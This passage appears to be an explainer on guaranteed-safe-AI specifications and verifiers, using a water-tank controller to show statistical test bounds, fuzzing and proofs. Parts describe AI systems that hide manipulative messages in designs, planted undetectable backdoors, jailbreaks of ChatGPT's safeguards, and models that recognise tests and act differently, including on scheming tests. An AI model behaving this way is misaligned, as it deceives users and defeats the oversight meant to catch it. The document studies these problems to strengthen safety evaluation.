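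Dalrymple and colleagues connect this kind of failure with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A proxy for harm may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once an AI optimises for the proxy. A stronger optimiser requires a more accurate network.

It is also hard to show that the miss rate is low. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 2 per cent, the installer would have to test the network on 149 independent cases of harm without a miss. The building has no record of that many cases, and staged accidents may not look like real ones.

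False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the network wrongly flags harm in one step out of 1,000, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 63 per cent. No controller could then meet the specification, however safe it was. For any controller to pass, the false-alarm rate has to be around one in a million.

Several researchers have tried to account for such errors in the final guarantee. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) attaches an error bound and a confidence level to each learned term, such as "pedestrian", and proposes a statistical guarantee on the whole formula. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) shows how to calculate the probability that a system obeys a temporal-logic rule, given how often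 its classifier makes each kind of mistake. Separating the kinds of mistake helps because some matter more than others. A car will probably still brake if it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, but it will not if it mistakes the pedestrian for empty road. Both approaches need error rates that hold in the conditions the system will meet.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the neural term by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. For example, a rule that a car never hits anything needs only positions and shapes, even though nobody can formally define a correct pedestrian detector. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for safety. For the tank, "no water escapes except through the taps" would rule out harm from floods but not from bacteria, and it would also forbid a few harmless drips.

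### S5: rules that an AI writes and people audit

At S5, an AI drafts the formal rules and people check every part. The tank could then have rules about pressure, temperature and night-time noise that the installer would never have had time to write.

Auditors can approve rules that are each sensible but conflict with one another. One rule might require the pump to run at full power when the gauge reads below 20 litres, while another requires it to stop when the gauge is faulty. If the gauge sticks at 15 litres, the controller cannot obey both. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "rulebook" for self-driving cars that sets priorities among conflicting rules. A rule can also be too easy to satisfy. For example, a controller that never sounds the alarm will obey the rule "whenever the alarm sounds, the pump stops".

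AI could also help with the audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For example, given "the level never exceeds 100 litres" and "no water reaches the floor", it might find the case of a burst pipe, which breaks only the second rule.

### How faithful are AI-written specifications?

The more often the AI misstates the requirement, the more errors the auditors have to catch. Measurements of this error rate are recent, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the quality of AI-written specifications as "largely unexamined".

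Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models a programming problem in English together with a C program meant to solve it, and asked for a formal specification. In 903 cases the program was wrong, but the models weren't told. If a specification is faithful, an attempt to prove that the faulty program meets it should fail. Depending on the model, only 24 to 26 per cent of the faulty programs received a valid specification that automatic tests classed as faithful.

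Most of the remaining specifications were invalid, impossible to classify, or wrong but still made the proof fail. But in 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the verifier approved the faulty program. In 74 of these cases the specification was too weak to reveal the error, and in the other 111 it repeated the program's mistake. In the same way, an AI shown a controller that stops pumping at 104 litres might write "the level never exceeds 104", even though the installer asked for no overflow.

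These figures may be too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, and their automatic tests could not classify 42 per cent of the valid specifications from GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models. People who checked 50 of GPT-5.5's specifications by hand judged 15 to be faithful, compared with 7 for the automatic tests.

The results for correct programs show why a successful proof is weak evidence of faithfulness. When the models were given only the code, 23 per cent of their specifications passed verification, compared with 18 per cent when they were also given the English requirement. One problem described a growing rhombus of cells step by step, while the program used a formula. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification, and the proof was immediate. Given the requirement as well, it wrote a step-by-step definition that may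 have been more faithful, but the automatic prover couldn't prove that the formula matched it.

Checking a specification seems easier than writing a faithful one. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement, some with deliberate errors. In their example, the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. All 182 of the defective specifications they tested in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, still passed the verifier.

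A language model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement scored between 80 and 84 per cent, the average of its success rates on faithful and faulty pairs. Amster and colleagues then had one model translate the formal statement back into English without seeing the requirement, and another compare the translation with the requirement. This raised the scores to between 88 and 93 per cent.

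The two-step method caught 88 per cent of the faulty statements in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. A single model given the same list of harmless rewordings and common errors caught 96 per cent, though it also rejected more of the faithful statements. A missed error in a safety specification usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the single model could be the better choice there despite its lower average.

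*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check formalisations without a correct version to compare against. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 formalised rules from two Texas legal codes, translated the results back into English and formalised them again. A rule passed if its two formal versions were logically equivalent. Rules that failed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. A rule would still pass if the model misread it in the same way both times.

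None of these studies tested a safety specification for an AI system, where "correct" is harder to define than in a programming contest. They do suggest that much of the assurance at S5 has to come from the human audit.

### S6: a formal definition of harm

An S6 specification covers something as broad as harm without relying on a neural network for its meaning. A developer could avoid defining harm by requiring, for example, that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require reliably reading the beliefs of a black-box system.

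Dalrymple and colleagues instead take a definition from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. It uses a causal model in which every outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 for the person concerned. The model also contains a default utility d, which represents what that person could normally expect. An action x harms the person if it leads to an outcome o such that

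1. u(o) < d, and
2. for some alternative action x′ and some better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The second condition needs a careful definition of "caused". Suppose the controller overfills the tank and floods the cellar a minute before a storm that would have flooded it anyway. The cellar would have flooded even without the controller's mistake, so the mistake fails a simple "but for" test of causation. Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to be held fixed while the action changes. In this case, the storm did not cause the flood, because the tank was already overflowing. If we hold fixed that the storm did not cause a flood, the cellar stays dry when the controller stops in time, so the controller's action was a cause.

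The default is harder to deal with. Suppose electricity is expensive between six and seven in the evening, so the controller keeps the pump off. The tank runs dry, and a tenant on the top floor can't have a shower. Her utility is 0.6, and it would have been 1 if the controller had turned the pump on, so the second condition holds.

Whether the controller harmed her now depends entirely on the default, d. If her lease promises running water at all hours, the default is 1, so the controller harmed her by leaving her with a utility of 0.6. If the lease says that the supply may stop in the evening, the default is 0.6. The same outcome is then no longer below the default, so the controller merely failed to benefit her.

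Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a diner who decides not to tip a waiter. They count this as harm in the United States, where the waiter can expect a tip, but not in a European country where he can't. They give no general recipe for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage, since reasonable people disagree about such cases. That is fair for a definition meant to clarify disputes, but a verifier needs a default value for every person and situation before it can start. A comprehensive specification would therefore have to settle thousands of small questions like the one about the lease.

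Richens, Beard and Thompson, who propose a rival definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), argue that a single default can't always give the right answers. In one of their cases, Eve does something plainly harmful, while Alice merely keeps golf clubs she could have given to Bob. A default high enough to count Eve's action as harm would also count Alice's as harm.

The verdict can also depend on which options the world model contains. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that injures its driver, Bob, by swerving into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. Bob's utility is 0.5 if his car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car and 1 if he escapes unhurt. The default utility is also 1. If the car could only swerve or carry on, swerving harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because carrying on would have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted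 him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes alerting Bob as an option, with him steering clear as the result, then swerving strictly harmed him.

This example shows why the definition is hard to turn into a safety rule. If the car can only swerve or carry on, both options harm Bob, so nothing it does can satisfy a specification that forbids all harm. A specification that forbids only strict harm would let the car swerve, but whether an action is allowed would then depend on which options the model includes.

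Deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to matter in practice because they have small causal models in mind, but the verifier's model of a city or an economy would be large. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition of harm only a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

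### S7: can everything people want be a specification?

An S7 specification would encode everything that humans might want, in every context. Nobody has drafted one. People's wants conflict and change, and people often don't know what they want until they see the alternatives.

S7 also fits badly with Dalrymple and colleagues' condition that an AI should be able to satisfy any specification completely, so that it has no reason to do more. The overflow rule meets this condition because the controller has nothing more to gain once it keeps the level below the rim. An AI that has to make the water supply as good as possible can always improve it further, and might divert the neighbours' water to do so.

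A score limited to values between 0 and 1 may still always have room to rise. For example, if the score is 1 − 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of litres in reserve, it never reaches 1, and another litre always raises it. Even a finite list of wants may be impossible to satisfy in full, because the wants can conflict. For instance, one resident may want silence after ten o'clock while another wants a bath at midnight, which will start the noisy pump.

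A pass mark would fix this. For instance, the specification could count as fully satisfied when every resident gets at least 90 per cent of what they want. But somebody would have to choose the pass mark and decide how to weigh one resident's bath against another's sleep. The result would probably be a better safety specification than a complete account of human wants, but it would no longer match the definition of S7.

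### Breadth against rigour

The specification scale measures both breadth and rigour. The step from S3 to S4 allows a specification to cover broader concepts but introduces a neural network that nobody can interpret. The step from S4 to S5 replaces such networks with parts that people have read, which adds rigour but may add no breadth. For example, a single rule about the water level is S3 if the installer writes it and S5 if an AI writes it and somebody audits it.

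The tank's two main rules give different assurance to the owner of a shop in the cellar and to the family upstairs. Under the S3 rule, the cautious controller has a probability of overflow of exactly 0 in the model. To rely on this, the shop owner has to trust only the model and the height of the rim. The S4 rule gives a bound of 0.00102 on harm of any kind, but only if the network's miss rate really is 2 per cent under this controller, so he should put more trust in the S3 claim. The family are worried about bacteria, which the S3 claim doesn't cover, so they have to rely on the weaker S4 claim or ask for a separate rule about water quality.

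The paper's ranking rule puts S4 above S3 because a network that correctly recognised harm would support a more useful specification than a limit on the water level. But the rule's condition "if successfully implemented" assumes that the network works, and the network's errors are the main reason to doubt an S4 claim.

The installer can use both rules, because adding the S4 rule doesn't weaken the proof of the S3 rule. She should report their grades separately. If she reports only S4, readers can't tell that the overflow part is exact, and if she reports only S3, they can't tell that anyone considered harm. She should also state each property in words, because a grade doesn't show how much of the total risk lies outside the specification.

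### The dispute over sufficient specifications

In a forum discussion of the 2024 paper, one critic said he had seen no plausible case for a specification that is both sufficient for safety and achievable. Formal boundaries around people and objects, which Dalrymple has proposed, seemed achievable to him but clearly insufficient. He used influence on people's minds as a test case, asking what specification would let an AI radically change his ideas without driving him insane. He suspected that finding an adequate one would be about as hard as formalising human values as a whole.

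Dalrymple largely accepted this for general-purpose chatbots at or above human level. He thought that, until somebody solves the larger problem of human values, such systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people have agreed on in advance. But he argued that AI could bring enormous economic growth without giving anyone direct access to a general-purpose system. People could agree on specifications for narrow tasks. For example, a specification could require robots to install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and to speak to people only from a highly structured script.

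The critic still worried that a malicious system might manipulate people indirectly. Dalrymple had himself warned that the AI could do this by hiding harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design that meets the specification. He expected training that penalises needless complexity to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and wanted to fund an experiment on it. The critic pointed out that an AI can also manipulate by leaving things out, which adds no complexity. He thought the proposal amounted to saying that nobody had yet found a way in which the system was unsafe, a much weaker claim than "guaranteed safe".

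The critic also feared that an AI required to satisfy many possible specifications at once, because nobody knows which one is right, would do nothing or would lock the world into whichever path looked least harmful. Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing was the most likely failure, but said that some valuable and ambitious tasks could be specified without causing it. He proposed guarding against lock-in by penalising an AI for narrowing the future more than safety requires, and by limiting how far ahead its goals reach. The critic replied that such a penalty could work against many things that people want to stay likely but that no specification mentions. A time limit would also seem to remove any guarantee about what happens afterwards.

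A system that does nothing fails safely only where inaction is harmless. If a lease promises running water, a controller that never pumps harms the tenants. The solar-panel robots can usually stop work without causing harm, which is partly why their task is a good candidate for a narrow specification.

The critic's objection is strongest for AI systems that advise or persuade people, and Dalrymple offered no specification for those. His case for narrow tasks is better, although the hidden-message problem shows that even a narrow task can have broad effects on people. He also acknowledged that such tasks would not be enough to end the period of acute risk from AI. Developers who build general-purpose systems would still need a specification that nobody in the exchange knew how to write.

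## Verifying by tests: from ad hoc trials to searches that would cover every input

The installer has a model of the tank and a rule against overflow, and she must now check whether the controller obeys the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues rank eleven kinds of verifier. From V1 to V7, the verifier runs the controller on a real tank or in a simulation built from the world model, and looks for failures. V8 to V10 add bounds and proofs.

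| Level | Procedure | Output | What she can say if no failure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | None that yields a figure | None | Nothing quantitative |
| V1 | Ad hoc trials | Any failures she happens to cause | "The things I tried went well" |
| V2 | A standard set of tests | A score that others can reproduce | "It passed these tests" |
| V3 | A test template with random contents | A count of failures | "In conditions drawn this way, it fails in fewer than 3/n of runs" |
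| V4 | Black-box fuzzing | Inputs that cause failures | "This tool found nothing with this much effort" |
| V5 | White-box fuzzing | The same, plus a record of which internal parts ran | "It found nothing, and it exercised these parts" |
| V6 | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | Any failures so far | "If there is a failure, the search would find it eventually" |
| V7 | The same, combined with white-box fuzzing | Any failures so far, probably sooner | "The same, and we searched the likeliest places first" |

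### Trials and standard test sets

At V0, the installer may have a persuasive argument that the controller is safe, but the customer gets no number to compare with the risk he is willing to accept.

At V1, the installer tries whatever occurs to her. She opens all the taps, closes them again and unplugs the gauge. Any flood she causes reveals a real problem. If there is no flood, she has learned only that these trials didn't cause one, and another installer would have tried different things.

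At V2, everyone runs the same tests. A trade body might publish 50 scenarios, so that a buyer can compare two controllers and an auditor can repeat the results. But a manufacturer can tune its controller to those scenarios. They also aren't a random sample of the conditions in real buildings, so passing them all doesn't imply any particular failure rate in use.

### Random tests and the 3/n bound

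At V3, a program fills in a test template at random. For the tank, it might choose the starting level and the amount that people draw in each step. If the installer knows the distribution the program samples from, and the runs are independent, she can use a set of runs with no failures to calculate a statistical upper bound on the chance of failure under that distribution.

Suppose the controller floods the building in a fraction p of such runs. The chance of n runs without a flood is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

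1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the exact counts: 29 clean trials bound the failure rate below 10 per cent, 299 below 1 per cent and 2,995 below 0.1 per cent. After 3,000 clean runs, the installer can say that the controller floods in fewer than 0.1 per cent of runs, because a controller that flooded more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. If one of the 3,000 runs floods, the bound rises to about 0.16 per cent.

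Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example. They conclude that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate in the same conditions is "probably" below one per million miles. "Probably" is accurate but weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so the confidence is only about 63 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about three failures per million miles, and lowering the bound to one would take three million miles without a failure.

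Similar test runs provide less evidence than independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 3,000 runs consist of 120 household patterns with 25 variations each, and ρ is 0.1, they provide as much evidence as about 880 independent runs. The bound is then roughly 0.34 per cent.

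The installer also mustn't restart the count after each flood without fixing anything. A controller that floods in 0.1 per cent of runs has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a flood, so it will eventually pass if she keeps trying.

Even a properly calculated bound covers only the conditions that the program samples. If the program makes every draw between 0 and 5 litres equally likely, the lazy policy, which always pumps 2 litres, will almost certainly pass, although it floods an empty building.

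### Fuzzing

A black-box fuzzer at V4 would soon catch the lazy policy. It starts with random draws, measures the peak water level, changes some of the draws and keeps the changes that raise the peak. Smaller draws raise the peak, so the fuzzer moves towards the case of an empty building, where no one draws water and the policy lets it flood.

Other failures give no such clue. Suppose a programmer has added a leak alarm. If the level falls for 40 steps in a row, the controller pumps at full power from then on, whatever the gauge reads. The tank will then overflow once people stop drawing water. A fuzzer that favours high water will avoid long periods of heavy use, so it is unlikely to trigger the alarm. A white-box fuzzer, at V5, can also track the controller's count of consecutive falls and keep inputs that raise it from 10 to 20 and then to 39, even though the water is falling.

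White-box fuzzers often measure coverage, the share of the program's parts that the tests have run. Full coverage doesn't establish safety. The line that turns on the pump runs in almost every test, but it causes a flood only when the tank is nearly full.

Coverage feedback also helps little if the inputs are poor. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) reports an experiment on VerCors, a tool for proving programs correct. Fuzzing guided directly by coverage found no bugs, because VerCors immediately rejected most of the inputs as malformed. Fuzzing that built its inputs from a grammar did find bugs. A template that produces sensible inputs can therefore matter more than seeing the system's internals.

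Knowing when to stop fuzzing is also hard. *SAFuzz* (2026) describes an earlier tool that stops when its coverage of the code it flags as vulnerable stops increasing. But coverage can stop increasing either because the fuzzer has reached all of that code or because it is stuck.

The 3/n bound does not apply to fuzzing, because the fuzzer chooses each input based on earlier responses, so the inputs are not independent trials. Kaur counts a whole fuzzing campaign as one trial and proposes measuring how well such campaigns distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. The installer could run the fuzzer on copies of the controller with planted faults and on copies she knows are acceptable. If it reported failures in 90 per cent of the faulty copies and 10 per cent of the acceptable ones, a clean campaign would cut the odds that the real controller is faulty by a factor of nine.

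Random testing would need about 4,400 runs without a failure to shift the odds between failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent by the same amount. Kaur chose these figures for illustration. Planting faults works as a method only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones.

### Searches that would cover every input

At V6, the search would eventually reach every possible input. A simple version picks each draw at random, so every sequence of draws has some chance of occurring in each run. If people draw a whole number of litres from 0 to 5 at each step, a run of 1,000 steps has 6¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 779 digits.

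V7 still covers every input eventually, but it starts where failures seem most likely. For a neural network, the verifier can calculate which small changes to the input would raise the risk most, and make those changes. It might use nine-tenths of its runs for this search and the rest for random inputs. The search would probably find the lazy policy's flood quickly, and the random runs would ensure that no input was permanently left out.

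That promise is asymptotic, meaning it holds only in the limit. Suppose the controller opens the pump fully whenever someone enters a particular 20-digit service code. A search that tried a million codes a second would need more than three million years to try them all, so a first year without failures would not rule out such a code. V8 adds a formula for how much the search still has to cover.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) prove that as random testing continues, the probability that the next run reveals a new kind of failure falls towards zero, provided that the system's possible outputs form a countable set. But nobody can say in advance how fast it will fall, because for any number of tests, there could be a system with so many rare kinds of failure that the probability is still close to 1.

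A useful bound therefore has to use the test results. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 3,000 tests produced six kinds of failure once each, that chance is about 0.2 per cent. Li, Hays and colleagues developed an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often developers check it and whenever they stop testing. Their basic method needs independent tests drawn from the conditions of use, which makes it closer to V3 than to V6.

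### Finding failures and measuring how common they are

Although V6 is three levels above V3, V3 gives the installer a numerical bound after 3,000 runs, while V6 alone gives none at any finite time. Random tests from a well-chosen distribution are therefore more useful if she has to decide this week whether to connect the pump. If the random runs in a V6 search are also independent draws from a known distribution, she can apply the 3/n bound to them, but that bound comes from the random sampling, not from the guarantee of eventual coverage.

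The order follows from the paper's ranking rule, because a search that covered every input would find every failure. For the tank, such a search would have to test 6¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. The order from V3 to V7 is therefore a reasonable ranking of how thoroughly each method could search, but a misleading ranking of what engineers can claim when they stop searching.

Fuzzing is better than random testing at finding failures but worse at measuring how common they are. The installer can fuzz the controller, fix the failures she finds, and then run 3,000 fresh random tests on the repaired version. She should report both results, since a single V grade would hide one of them.

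### When testing and use differ

In the self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. The million clean miles would then be a poor guide to the next million. There is no general limit on how much worse a system can perform when conditions differ from those in its tests. If a controller is tested only in occupied buildings and customers install it only in empty holiday homes, it could flood almost every home despite never causing a flood in testing.

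Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, the test requests averaged 0.18 when compared with one another and 0.057 when compared with the real queries. A clean result on such a set therefore doesn't by itself support a claim about ordinary use. The test requests may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble ordinary queries, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

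Attackers look for inputs that cause failures rather than choosing inputs at random. If one sequence of draws in a billion causes a flood, random tests will correctly show a tiny failure rate, but a vandal who discovers the sequence can use it every night. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for several months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

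Somebody may even have planted the failure. If the 20-digit service code appears in the controller's program, a white-box tool can read it and try it. But the program could store only a cryptographic hash of the service code, a scrambled version from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The tool could establish that some service code opens the pump but could not find that code. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a neural network that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

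### Models that recognise tests

The pump controller responds to a given gauge reading the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model may detect signs of a test and behave differently. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve language models could distinguish tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts of chats and agent tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the user had a genuine need or wanted to see how the model would respond. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

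The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

These figures depend partly on the materials. In a separate comparison, which model wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Choosing questions that suited one model could lower another's AUROC by as much as 0.08. The real conversations also came from public sources and may not match any company's traffic.

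The researchers asked the models directly, so the study measures whether they *can* recognise a test, not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that some models do change their behaviour. In tests for scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, reasoning explicitly about being tested could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it suspected it was being tested.

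Suppose a model misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real, and it identifies 90 per cent of tests as tests. If developers run 3,000 tests and see no misbehaviour, only about 300 of those tests are informative, so the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour in real use rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If the model identifies every test, the results give no bound, however many tests developers run. An AUROC can't be used as the 90 per cent figure, because it is measured by asking models a direct question.

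More realistic tests should help, but perhaps only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A well-informed model could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

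Developers whose models answer billions of queries need to know about failures far rarer than a few thousand tests can reveal. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, using its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

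To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make a version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version and then corrected for the change. For example, if the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered version gives it once in 10, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. In 500 samples, the altered version would give this answer about 50 times. Those 50 count as 0.05 harmful answers, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000.

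The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It gives the right value on average, but a single estimate can be too low. If the original model can give a type of harmful answer that the altered version rarely produces, 500 samples will probably miss it. The language model that judges the answers can also make mistakes.

The estimated probability of a harmful answer can differ greatly between similar requests. For the model Phi-4, it was about one in a million for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19 per cent for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings.

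Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from tested queries to a much larger number of untested ones. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, suggests that for the highest scores

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

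They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 900 queries, for instance, they can estimate the score that only one query in 90,000 would exceed.

They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across their experiments on this measure, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, which a sound bound would never do.

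The installer could apply the same idea to the ten highest water levels in 900 runs. If all ten come from ordinary evenings, the line through them contains no information about the leak alarm. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they acknowledge that the sample may be too small to show how the extremes behave. They checked their forecasts against at most a few hundred thousand queries, far fewer than a widely used model receives in a day.

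Newer methods aim to make sampling more efficient. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. It reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling, for both small and large models. An estimator with a mathematical guarantee would go further. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes one that tracks how probabilities pass through a network layer by layer, but its guarantees cover only networks with random weights and simple input distributions, not trained language models.

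## Verifying by bounds and proofs

When a search finds no flood, the installer still doesn't know how much the search missed. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at V8, V9 or V10, whose result also covers untested behaviour.

| Level | Procedure | Output | What the installer can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | A search with a formula for how much it has covered | Any failures so far, and a limit on what remains | "At most this share is still unchecked" |
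| V9 | A method that never overstates safety in the model | An upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | "In this model, the tank floods with at most this probability" |
| V10 | The same, with a short proof | The bound, and a proof that people can read | "The same, and you can follow the argument yourself" |

The paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI also accepts asymptotic guarantees, which V6 and V7 can provide, so a system could count as guaranteed safe without having a strong guarantee. V8 is the more useful threshold for a customer, because the customer has to decide about the pump after a finite search.

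### V8: a limit on what remains untested

Suppose a controller has a million possible inputs, all equally likely in use, and always responds to the same input in the same way. The installer has tested 990,000 of them without a failure. Even if the other 10,000 all fail, the probability of failure is at most 1 per cent.

Unlike the 3/n bound, this limit is certain and doesn't depend on how she chose the tests. If she chose them at random, a failing input would have had a 99 per cent chance of being tested, so she can also be 99 per cent confident that no input fails. But if she started with ordinary evenings, the untested inputs may be the ones that occur when the building is empty, and every one of them could cause a flood.

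The limit depends on all inputs being equally likely. If the untested ones make up 30 per cent of the inputs that occur in August, the limit for August is 30 per cent. The installer has no guarantee against a vandal who picks the input until she has covered all million inputs.

She can't test the tank's 6¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of draws one at a time, since a million tests would cover less than one part in 10⁷⁷² of them. But one test can sometimes cover many sequences. Suppose a controller adds 2 litres in each of the first 20 steps and then stops. Drawing less water can never lower the level, so the run in which nobody draws any has the highest level at every step. That run peaks at 90 litres, so no sequence of draws can take the level above 90.

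The same shortcut fails for the cautious policy, which pumps 4 litres when the level is 96 or below. At 97 litres the pump stays off, so the level doesn't change if nobody draws water. If somebody draws 1 litre, the level falls to 96 and the pump can then raise it to 100.

V8 and V9 overlap. The 1 per cent limit also fits the definition of V9, because the true probability of failure can't exceed it. The two levels are easier to tell apart when a system responds partly at random, as language models do, because a search can then cover an input without showing that the input is safe.

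### Estimates that narrow over time

Some verifiers give a rough answer quickly and improve it for as long as they run. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for neural networks. It tightens a lower and an upper bound on the network's worst-case result until the two almost meet or the search stops early.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such verifiers in a footnote to their formal definition. At time t, the verifier returns a set V(t) of possible values for ψ, the degree to which the system meets its specification. The footnote requires that

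V(t) ⊆ V(t′) whenever t ≤ t′,

so that every earlier set lies inside every later one. This appears to be the wrong way round. Suppose the verifier reports a value between 0.5 and 1 after a minute, and between 0.990 and 0.999 after an hour. The estimate has improved, but it breaks the printed condition. A verifier that started with 0.99 to 1 and ended with 0 to 1 would satisfy it. The footnote describes "increasingly accurate estimates", which fits the reverse condition, V(t′) ⊆ V(t).

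The direction affects when the installer can stop. Suppose her customer accepts any value of at least 0.99. If later sets lie inside earlier ones, she can stop as soon as the whole set is above 0.99, because further computation can't take it below. Under the printed condition, further computation could make an acceptable result unacceptable.

Besides meeting the corrected condition, a sound verifier must keep the true value inside every set. The condition alone would allow estimates of 0.95 to 1 and then 0.98 to 1 when the true value is 0.6.

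### V9: a proof for the tank

The controller from the earlier example adds at most 4 litres when the level is below 90 and keeps the pump off at 90 or above. The installer can prove by induction that the level always stays below 100.

1. At the start, the level is 50.
2. If the level is below 90, one step can add at most 4 litres, so the next level is below 94.
3. If the level is at least 90 but below 100, the pump is off and the level cannot rise.

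The level therefore starts below 100, and no step can take it from below 100 to 100 or more. The proof covers every sequence of draws and any number of steps, and she didn't have to simulate any runs. A statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false is called an invariant.

The statement an engineer wants to prove is often true but not an invariant by itself. Suppose the gauge shows the level from one step ago. "The level is below 100" allows a state where the gauge reads 89 and the actual level is 99, in which case the controller would pump and the tank would overflow. The proof has to show why that state can never arise.

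A stronger statement solves the problem: the level is below 98, and if the gauge reads below 90, the level is below 94. When the gauge reads below 90, adding 4 litres to a level below 94 leaves it below 98. When the gauge reads 90 or more, the pump is off, so the level stays below 98. The current level becomes the next reading, so if that reading is below 90, adding at most 4 litres leaves the next level below 94. This statement is harder to find than to check.

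Now return to the working gauge and suppose that the pump can stick on, with a probability of at most 10⁻⁶ in each step. If it never sticks, the tank never overflows. The probability of an overflow in 1,000 steps is therefore at most the probability that the pump sticks at least once, and

1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻³.

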